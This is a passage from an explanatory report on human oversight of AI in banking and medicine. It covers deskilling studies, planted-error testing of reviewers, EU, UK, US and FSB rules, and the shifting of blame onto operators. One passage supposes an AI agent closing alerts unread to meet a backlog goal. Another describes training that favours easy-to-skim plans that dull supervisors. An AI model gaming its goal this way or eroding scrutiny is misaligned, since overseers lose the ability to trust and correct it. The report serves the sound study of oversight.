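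The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection lasted. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, as would happen if those initial rates had been high partly by chance. Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, which was below the earlier unaided rate, though the difference could be due to chance. A change in workload, a change in patients or a loss of attention could each have lowered both the aided and unaided rates.

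The clinical harm is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy. But the study was too small to rule out an increase or decrease of about half.

"Deskilling" may be the wrong word for the fall, even if AI caused it. The endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and 47% of their colonoscopies in the second period were still unaided. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced people are unlikely to change much in a few months, though they say this about skill drift from causes other than AI. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when working without it, which would be a change in attention. They also cite a mammography study in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support.

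Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant decline. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, doing 5,013 colonoscopies in all. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, but the two differ in important ways:

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
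|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Unaided, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| When the last measurement took place | While AI was in use on other days | After AI was removed | After AI was removed |

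For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the two measures are not equivalent, because the Norwegian study would not detect a fall confined to growths smaller than 5 mm. The stable number of advanced adenomas in Poland suggests that the fall there may have involved mostly less serious growths.

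Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the endoscopists were still using AI on other days. That fits an explanation based on attention. But the effect could persist at a bank that keeps its copilot, because its reviewers would also keep using AI. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after the software arrived. However, that study lasted three years, long enough for ordinary learning to hide some decline.

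The less experienced Norwegians, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, their odds of finding polyps were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03), after adjusting for which endoscopists did the examinations. Their unadjusted rate was higher than before, at 36.3%, but endoscopists with higher detection rates did more of the final examinations. The group seems to have performed better with the software without learning much from it, although the evidence is limited because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All of them had learned the basics before the study, so it cannot show what happens to people who train with AI from the start.

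A decline could be larger or smaller at an alert desk than in an endoscopy clinic. The Polish endoscopists found something in about a quarter of patients, whereas reviewers encounter a miss in one closure out of 467 and seldom learn the outcome. However, reviewers can stop and reread a file.

If researchers had looked only at the second period of the Polish study, AI would have appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. The earlier unaided rate of 28.4% makes that benefit doubtful. A bank should therefore measure its reviewers' performance before it introduces a copilot, because staff who later work without it may no longer be a fair comparison.

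### Does overseeing AI agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people become worse at supervising AI agents the longer they do it. Supervision requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, and in their view long use of AI weakens all three.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop through training, though they do not demonstrate it in a deployed system. Developers often use people's approvals as evidence that a system did well. If tired supervisors approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, training could favour such plans, which would then encourage even less scrutiny. A similar loop could arise at an alert desk if the bank reuses closed files as examples of harmless behaviour.

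Much of their evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, rather than people who supervise an agent. The endoscopists in the Polish study they cite were still examining patients themselves. They also cite a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. That may be because writing with help takes less effort, and the measurement doesn't establish that those people later became worse at finding errors.

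The self-reports are closer to the subject but less reliable. They include a blogger's complaint that approving a coding agent's work is stultifying and an anonymous Reddit post about having to babysit its output. People who find the work tolerable have less reason to write about it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but they are evidence of decline only if the developers relied on them more over time.

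This evidence supports the narrower claim that automation can reduce people's attention and certainly reduces their practice. To test the stronger claim, a bank could randomly assign reviewers to different amounts of copilot work for several months, then compare their sensitivity on the same set of known errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions. They think AI capabilities are changing too fast for people to adjust. The first argument is weaker for a copilot, because its reviewer does evaluate a result. The Norwegian study gives the objection some support, at least among doctors who had learned the task before they used AI.

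### Practice, rotation and simulation

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators evidently wanted to, since managers at one automated plant she knew of had to be present at night to stop them from switching the process to manual. A bank could have its reviewers work without the copilot for half a day each week, or about a tenth of their time.

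Neither colonoscopy study compared groups with different amounts of unaided practice, so neither tested it as a remedy. The Polish result gives some reason to doubt that it would work, since detection fell among people who did nearly half their work unaided. If detection fell because they had become less attentive, more practice might not have helped. Unaided practice could still protect skill over several years, but a study lasting a few months cannot measure that.

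To counter fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, or between aided and unaided versions of the same task. They draw on laboratory research into vigilance and automation but report no results for people who supervise AI agents. The coal miners who rotated between jobs coped better when the work became harder, but that comparison measured absence and output, not whether the miners noticed errors.

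Simulation is useful when the real event is too rare to practise on. Bainbridge cites training research in which simple pictures were enough to teach people to recognise some faults. This training did not prepare them for unknown faults, and unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so she recommends teaching general strategies. Staff on an alert desk could practise on old cases with known outcomes, with the copilot's summary hidden. Juniors could also learn from these cases if the copilot had taken over the ordinary ones. But a bank knows the outcome mainly for cases it investigated, so the exercises would favour kinds of laundering it already recognises.

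Planting errors for reviewers to find gives them practice and measures their performance. Airport security inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, and Mitchell and colleagues cite two studies that examined the results as a measure of screeners' performance. If the bank added one planted miss for every 50 real closures, its reviewers would read about 187 extra cases a month, which would take 19 hours. If the desk's true hit rate were 40%, a month of planted cases would be enough to estimate it to within about 7 percentage points. Each reviewer would see only about 28 of them, too few to judge an individual in one month. Bainbridge warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The bank should therefore tell reviewers that it plants test cases, and identify each one afterwards.

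Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether reviewers spend less time on each case while their approval rate stays the same. That could mean they have stopped reading carefully or have become faster with experience. The share of planted errors they catch would help the bank tell which.

Some skills may not be worth preserving. Bainbridge notes that where shutting down a process is simple and cheap, the plant can shut it down automatically, so operators don't need the skill to rescue the process. A bank can similarly let analysts forget how to format a report if the work can wait during an outage and someone can easily check the result. But reviewers need to be able to judge whether a customer's explanation makes sense in order to catch the copilot's misses. How much of that skill they can safely lose depends on how well they perform with the copilot, which the bank can track by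 comparing their hit rate on similar planted cases from year to year.

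## What regulators require of human oversight

Laws and supervisors' guidance regulate the conditions for human oversight, such as training, authority and records, far more than its results. Most of the duties fall on the supplier that builds a tool or the firm that uses it, and few on the reviewer who checks its output. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed duties. It covers some of the tools that banks and hospitals use to manage risk, but probably not the copilot in the running example.

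### Which risk tools count as high-risk in the EU

The Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system falls into that category if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses that matter most for risk management are:

- evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores
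- assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance
- deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare
- prioritising emergency calls and triaging emergency patients.

The credit entry in Annex III would cover a score for the bakery's owner as a sole trader, but not a score for a limited company. No entry in the annex covers a bank's monitoring of its customers' transactions, so the alert copilot doesn't need the credit entry's exception for systems that detect financial fraud. That exception might not protect the copilot anyway, because money laundering is not the same thing as fraud. The copilot's position could change if the bank also used its output to decide whether to give the bakery's owner a loan.

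A supplier can argue that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Suppliers cannot make this argument for systems that profile people, such as credit-scoring systems. Annex III also lists AI that monitors and evaluates employees' performance. If a bank used AI both to triage alerts and to rate the employees who review them, the rating system could therefore be high-risk while the triage system was unlisted.

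The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the duties were due to start. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the start date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that form part of regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

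### What Articles 14 and 26 demand

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly binds the supplier of an AI system (the "provider"), and Article 26 binds the firm that uses it (the "deployer"). A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is both. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) reproduces both articles as adopted.

Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 then lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

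| Point | The overseer must be able to | Limit in practice |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that a copilot can't search branch notes doesn't give the overseer the notes |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | People can know about a bias and still show it |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A correct reading of a summary doesn't reveal a missing record |
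| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The overseer also needs evidence about when to do so |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Stopping it doesn't correct the cases it has already handled |

Point (b) is the weakest. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about discrimination had no detectable effect on how far professionals followed the AI. A provider could probably satisfy point (b) with training material and an on-screen notice. Changing how professionals behave may require paying them differently, giving them more time or hiding the AI's recommendation at first, and the deployer controls most of these.

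Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 prescribes a number of people. Before a deployer acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it, with some exceptions in policing and border control. Because both must agree, either one can block a false match, which a majority vote would not allow. If each independently caught 40% of false matches, together they would catch 64%.

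Article 26 gives deployers these duties:

- **Use:** follow the provider's instructions (paragraph 1).
- **People:** assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (2). The firm remains free to organise its own staff for this (3).
- **Data:** make sure that any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative (4).
- **Monitoring:** watch how the system operates, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and notify the provider and the authorities of such risks and of serious incidents (5).
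- **Records:** keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months (6).
- **Information:** tell workers before using the system in their workplace (7), and tell individuals when it makes or helps to make decisions about them (11).
- **Authorities:** cooperate with them (12).

The remaining paragraphs deal with registration by public bodies, data-protection assessments and police use of biometric searches.

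"Authority" and "support" in paragraph 2 correspond to Mumford's distinction between being allowed to decide and having the means to do so. Support could reasonably include enough time and access to the underlying records, but the Act sets no maximum caseload. A bank that gave its credit reviewers two minutes per application could claim it had complied, and a regulator would have to argue that two minutes was too short.

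The Act also relies heavily on firms' own assessments. A provider of a credit-scoring system checks its own conformity with the rules and prepares technical documentation, which includes an assessment of the oversight measures. A bank that uses such a system must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe in that assessment how the bank implements oversight. The bank meets the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following existing financial rules on internal governance. Breaches of either article can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

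Regulators have not settled how they will test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. For example, a checklist might confirm that a system has an override button, while an experiment would measure whether people press it when the output is wrong. National guidance is also appearing, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

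### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

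For years, a firm could argue that Article 22 didn't apply because a person made the final decision. The EU Court of Justice narrowed that argument on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information for the bank's own decision.

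The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse loans almost every time. The Court reasoned that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would have no duty to explain the bank's decision and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

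The judgment makes actual reliance on a score relevant, so a firm can't point to its organisation chart alone. But the Court didn't say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score, and strong reliance on an accurate score can be reasonable. The case also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't directly settle how the law treats a copilot used inside one bank.

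European data protection authorities had already addressed human involvement within a single firm in guidelines revised in 2018. Under those guidelines, token involvement doesn't count. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees only a copilot's summary would struggle to meet that last condition. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

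At the alert desk, Article 22 is more relevant to escalations than to closures. The reviewers in the example accept all 670 of the copilot's recommendations to escalate. If escalation only starts a human investigation, it probably doesn't significantly affect the customer. If escalation automatically freezes the bakery's account, the copilot's recommendation looks much more like a decision.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, deals with such cases more directly. Article 76 allows banks to make decisions with AI, but requires meaningful human intervention before they accept, refuse or drop a customer, or change how closely they check them. The intervention must ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. Customers can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a suspicious transaction report. If an agent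 lowered the bakery's risk rating, and so reduced the checks on it, a person would have to be involved.

Closing an alert is not one of those listed decisions, although all 20 of the copilot's misses are closures. The bank still has general duties to monitor transactions and report suspicions, but it could argue that Article 76 doesn't require a person to review each closure. Like Article 22, Article 76 mainly protects customers from wrongful treatment, and a customer who is laundering money has no reason to challenge a wrongly closed alert.

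### Model risk, senior managers and banking supervisors

Banking supervisors have traditionally regulated how firms control their models, with less attention to the people who read the output. The current US guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued on 17 April 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance, and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

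SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes simple calculations and fixed rules not based on such theory. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are novel and changing rapidly.

One alert could therefore pass through three tools, only one of which the guidance covers. The guidance would not cover a fixed rule that flags every transfer above £100,000, but it would cover a statistical model that ranks the resulting alerts. It would not cover a copilot that writes summaries with a language model, even though the copilot's recommendation might influence the reviewer most.

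The bank is still responsible for controlling the copilot, even though the guidance excludes it. The Federal Reserve expects a bank to determine suitable controls through its general risk management, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the guidance the same way. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. As of 9 July 2026, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

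For the models it covers, SR 26-2 recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective people with the expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. A reviewer at the alert desk who reverses individual closures doesn't meet this description, because the model stays the same. The guidance also recommends outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's output with what happened. This is easier for loans, which borrowers either repay or don't, than for closed alerts. Under the guidance, banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code and data.

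The guidance is not itself enforceable. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, although they may act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

The UK's equivalent, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, is broader. It took effect on 17 May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The statement defines models to include those with qualitative output and does not exclude generative AI, so a copilot's written recommendation can fall within its scope. Its five principles cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce risk when a model performs badly. The regulator also expects firms to assess themselves against the principles every year and to make a senior manager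 responsible for the whole framework.

That last expectation draws on the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to UK banks since 2016. A regulator can take action against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. One of the designated roles is head of money-laundering reporting. Unlike a reviewer, the person in this role can usually press for more staff or a different copilot, and the relevant evidence is what they did with that power. The Financial Conduct Authority's conduct rules also place a personal duty on nearly all bank staff, including reviewers, to act with due skill, care and diligence.

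The Monetary Authority of Singapore published draft guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions it supervises and cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, complexity and the institution's reliance on it. The draft includes human oversight among the controls that should follow from that assessment. Such guidelines are not legally binding in Singapore, but the authority can consider a firm's compliance when it judges the firm's risk.

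The European Banking Authority (EBA) has concentrated on credit. In its loan origination guidelines, which have applied since June 2021, the EBA expects banks that automate credit decisions to understand the model's limitations, regularly check its output against results, and have procedures for overriding it and escalating cases. In November 2025, the EBA reported that it had found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking law and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Its anti-money-laundering responsibilities passed to a new EU authority at the start of 2026.

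An older EU rule, Article 174 of the 2013 Capital Requirements Regulation, is more specific about what the human should contribute. Banks that use statistical models to grade borrowers when calculating capital requirements must add human judgement and oversight, including reviews to find and limit errors caused by the models' weaknesses. The people involved must consider relevant information that the model did not, and the bank must document how it combines their judgement with the model's results. Requiring reviewers to consider what the model left out addresses errors of omission more directly than Article 14 of the AI Act does. Article 174 wouldn't cover the alert copilot, but the same instruction would suit the bakery case well.

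### Approval rules for AI agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has issued the most detailed guidance on AI agents in finance. It published a draft on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the FSB's 12 recommended practices, including human oversight as the tenth. The practices are voluntary, and the FSB expects large firms and critical uses to need more extensive safeguards than small firms and minor uses.

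The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) distinguished nominal oversight from meaningful oversight, in which people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentives rarely appear in other rules, although they affected behaviour among miners at the coal face and in the Commission's discrimination experiment. The FSB suggested rewarding reviewers for the quality of their oversight decisions, tracking when they override the AI, and assessing whether oversight is effective. It also wanted staff who had not designed a system to monitor it after deployment.

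The draft listed people in the loop, on the loop and in command, along with switches that halt or restrict a system and procedures that let customers appeal. It also included "AI-in-the-loop", in which software helps people monitor other software. For agents, it suggested listing forbidden actions and those that need approval, and requiring two people to authorise large payments.

The final text goes further on approvals: firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) lists five factors that determine how intensive oversight should be: how material the use is, its risk, and the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.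 Firms still have to turn these factors into specific triggers.

For the alert desk, a sensible trigger would be any step that is hard to undo, such as emailing the bakery's owner or lowering its risk rating. In the approval-fatigue example, reviewers spent 1,000 hours a month on an agent's routine requests. If only hard-to-undo steps triggered a request, and there were 300 of those a month, reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each, or 100 hours in total. However, a person would no longer review steps that look harmless, such as deciding which records to search, and an error in one of those could prevent the trigger from ever firing.

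The FSB also dropped advice that firms should adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", and replaced it with a warning that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes the report's point that agents' abilities can change when they receive new tools or prompts.

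Controls on employees assume some shared understanding. An analyst whose manager asks for a smaller backlog of alerts knows not to close them all unread, but an AI agent with the same goal might do so unless the bank rules it out. A good record is also weaker evidence about an agent than about an employee, since new tools or prompts can change an agent's behaviour overnight. Some controls on employees are still useful for agents, such as giving each one its own identity and only the access it needs.

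The draft suggested detecting "rubber-stamping" by investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, but a high agreement rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is careless. Of the copilot's 9,330 recommended closures, 20 were misses. A perfect reviewer would reverse only those 20 and agree 99.8% of the time, while a reviewer who reads nothing would agree 100% of the time and the reviewers in the example agree 98.9% of the time. The perfect reviewer's agreement rate is closer to the careless reviewer's than the ordinary reviewers' rate is, so an investigation would need to look at which cases people reversed.

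### Medicine and aviation

Regulators in medicine and aviation sometimes classify the tool by its relationship with the user, and the classification then determines how much regulation applies.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals from medical device regulation. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on it. This gives suppliers a reason to make the advice easy to check. But the software only has to be designed to allow this review, and the law doesn't require proof that busy doctors actually do it. The physicians who were more likely to follow wrong advice when a citation supported it could, in principle, have examined the evidence too.

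The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance defines three levels of AI. At level 1, AI assists a person. At level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, dividing tasks in a fixed way or, in closer collaboration, adjusting the division as they go. At level 3, the AI makes decisions and acts with much less human involvement, and at the top of that level people can't override it. By analogy, the alert copilot belongs at level 1, while an agent that closed alerts by itself would be closer to level 3. These levels show how much authority has passed from the person to the AI, which the phrase "human in the loop" does not.

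### Presence, effectiveness and accepted evidence

| Rule | Must a person take part in each case? | Must the oversight work? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match | The design must allow effective oversight | Supplier's self-assessment; the firm's staffing and logs |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | Yes, unless an exception applies | Human involvement must be more than a token | How strongly decisions depend on the score in practice |
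| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76 | Yes, for listed decisions about customers | Yes, it must ensure accuracy and appropriateness | Not specified |
| Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 174 | Human judgement must complement the model | Reviews must aim to find and limit errors | Validation; documents on how people and models are combined |
| SR 26-2 (US) | No | Experts must be able to get models changed | Validation and outcomes analysis |
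| SS1/23 and senior managers regime (UK) | No | Managers must take reasonable steps | Independent validation; annual self-assessment; records of managers' actions |
| Singapore's draft guidelines | No general rule | Oversight should match the assessed risk | Inventory and risk assessments |
| FSB practices | When a trigger set by the firm applies | Yes, but the practices are voluntary | Override patterns and assessments of the reviewers |
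| US exemption for clinical software | Yes, a professional uses the advice | The professional must be able to check its basis | The software's design and intended use |

None of these rules sets a minimum hit rate. A bank whose reviewers caught 8 of the copilot's 20 misses could probably satisfy every rule that applied to it, and so might one whose reviewers caught only 2, unless a supervisor asked for evidence of their performance. But a fixed minimum could penalize a bank for improving its copilot, because the hit rate depends on how hard the remaining errors are to see. Suppose a better copilot eliminated the 10 easiest misses, including all 8 that the reviewers used to catch. Their hit rate would fall from 40% to zero, even though only 10 misses would get past them instead of 12.

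## Whether the supervisor role puts responsibility in the wrong place

When one of the copilot's errors gets past the alert desk and is later discovered, the file will show that a named reviewer approved it. Some critics think that, besides failing to catch errors, this arrangement lets organisations use tools they could not otherwise defend and leaves the blame with people who had little say in choosing them.

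### Green's argument

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes this case about public bodies such as courts, police forces and welfare agencies. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Policies rely on people to correct the errors, biases and rigidity of algorithms.
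- People cannot do this reliably.
- The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe, and move blame from the leaders and vendors who chose them to front-line staff.
- Governments should therefore make an agency justify an algorithm, and prove that people can oversee it, before using it.

Green supports the claim about policies with a survey of 41 documents. Twenty restrict decisions that computers make alone, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none defines that precisely. The survey leans towards controversial cases, since ten of the documents concern American tools for predicting crime or child neglect. The claim fits data protection law well but the American and British rules on bank models less well, because those rules don't require a person to check each case.

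Evidence that people are unreliable comes from both laboratories and public services. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges erred in the other direction by frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

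The police misjudged how accurate their system was, but the judges' behaviour is harder to interpret. Green points out that risk scores leave out factors a judge has to weigh, so a higher detention rate doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. The racial gap is more troubling, because such a factor could explain it only if it differed between the two groups.

Green also gives a general reason for doubt, drawing on Bainbridge's irony that people have to check a system chosen because it outperforms them. He adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. His argument is persuasive when the person and the algorithm have the same evidence, but less so when the reviewer knows something about the bakery that the copilot doesn't.

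The premise therefore holds for some tasks however well the organisation designs them. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns human vision cannot detect. More time and training would not help a doctor check such a finding on the same image, although a biopsy might. For other tasks, the premise holds only if the design is poor. It fails for at least a few tasks, such as reviewing the court files, where AI assistance made reviewers more accurate. As another exception, Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child-welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

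Whether people count as effective overseers also depends on the standard they are held to. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding kinds of effective oversight: taking over when a system reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Much of Green's evidence concerns whether people improve on an algorithm's predictions, which is close to the most demanding kind. People who don't improve on the predictions can still prevent some serious harm.

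Green accepts that how good oversight can get is an open empirical question. He mentions promising designs, such as making people commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. His conclusion needs only a weaker premise than the one he defends. If oversight works in some settings and fails in others, an agency still has to find out whether it works in its own setting before relying on oversight there.

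### Does oversight make bad tools acceptable?

Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it is not allowed to change any sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

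In this case, a court relied on human discretion to approve a tool it distrusted. The case doesn't show how often this happens, or how many agencies would have rejected their tools without an oversight policy. Some might have used the same tools with no reviewer. Green doesn't compare places with and without oversight policies, so the size of the effect is unknown.

He gives an example of displaced blame from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, and the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have treated a match as weak evidence, but the chief was responsible for the decision to use such a system.

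Blame doesn't always move down to the person supervising the AI. In a British bank, the regulator can pursue a named executive under the senior managers regime, so where blame falls depends partly on the law.

Part of Green's objection applies even when human reviewers perform well. If a use of facial recognition is unjust even when it is accurate, a reviewer who removes its errors only makes that use harder to oppose. Green recommends banning such uses. For other uses, he proposes that an agency report on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The agency would test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring them after launch. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had to approve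 surveillance technology since 2018.

A bank has no equivalent of a city council, but it could adopt the requirement for evidence. Before the copilot goes live, the bank would measure what share of planted misses its reviewers catch, and it would not count the reviewers as a safeguard until it had a result.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the nearest person is blamed for the failure of a system they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In these accidents, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

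One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were sending water to the reactor because the instruments led them to believe there was too much. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers still led with human error. Coverage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, also focused on the pilots. They had responded wrongly after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, but Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other planes.

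Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to both accidents, but she objects to explanations that leave out the designers, managers and regulators. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

The way organisations define a malfunction makes this more than ordinary scapegoating. Under aviation rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover, the accident counts as the pilot's failure, even when the handover was the problem. The vendor of an AI copilot could shift responsibility in the same way by stating in its manual that staff must verify all output. Any miss that reached a closed file would then count as a failure by staff to verify.

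The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The operators had no way to see the malfunction, and the accidents were investigated for months before they were publicized. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly where an accident becomes public at once and the operator could have noticed something wrong. A missed money-laundering case usually surfaces slowly, which gives investigators time to look beyond the reviewer. But the signed file, which includes the reviewer's reasons, suggests that the reviewer understood the case.

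Elish chose her cases to explain a concept, so they don't show how common the pattern is. Htin describes a related trap for social workers who use predictive tools. If they override the tool and a tragedy occurs, people blame them for ignoring the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for the bias.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

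The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents that Uber had not programmed it to recognise and react to jaywalkers. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent and could not be avoided within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the operator instead.

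The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

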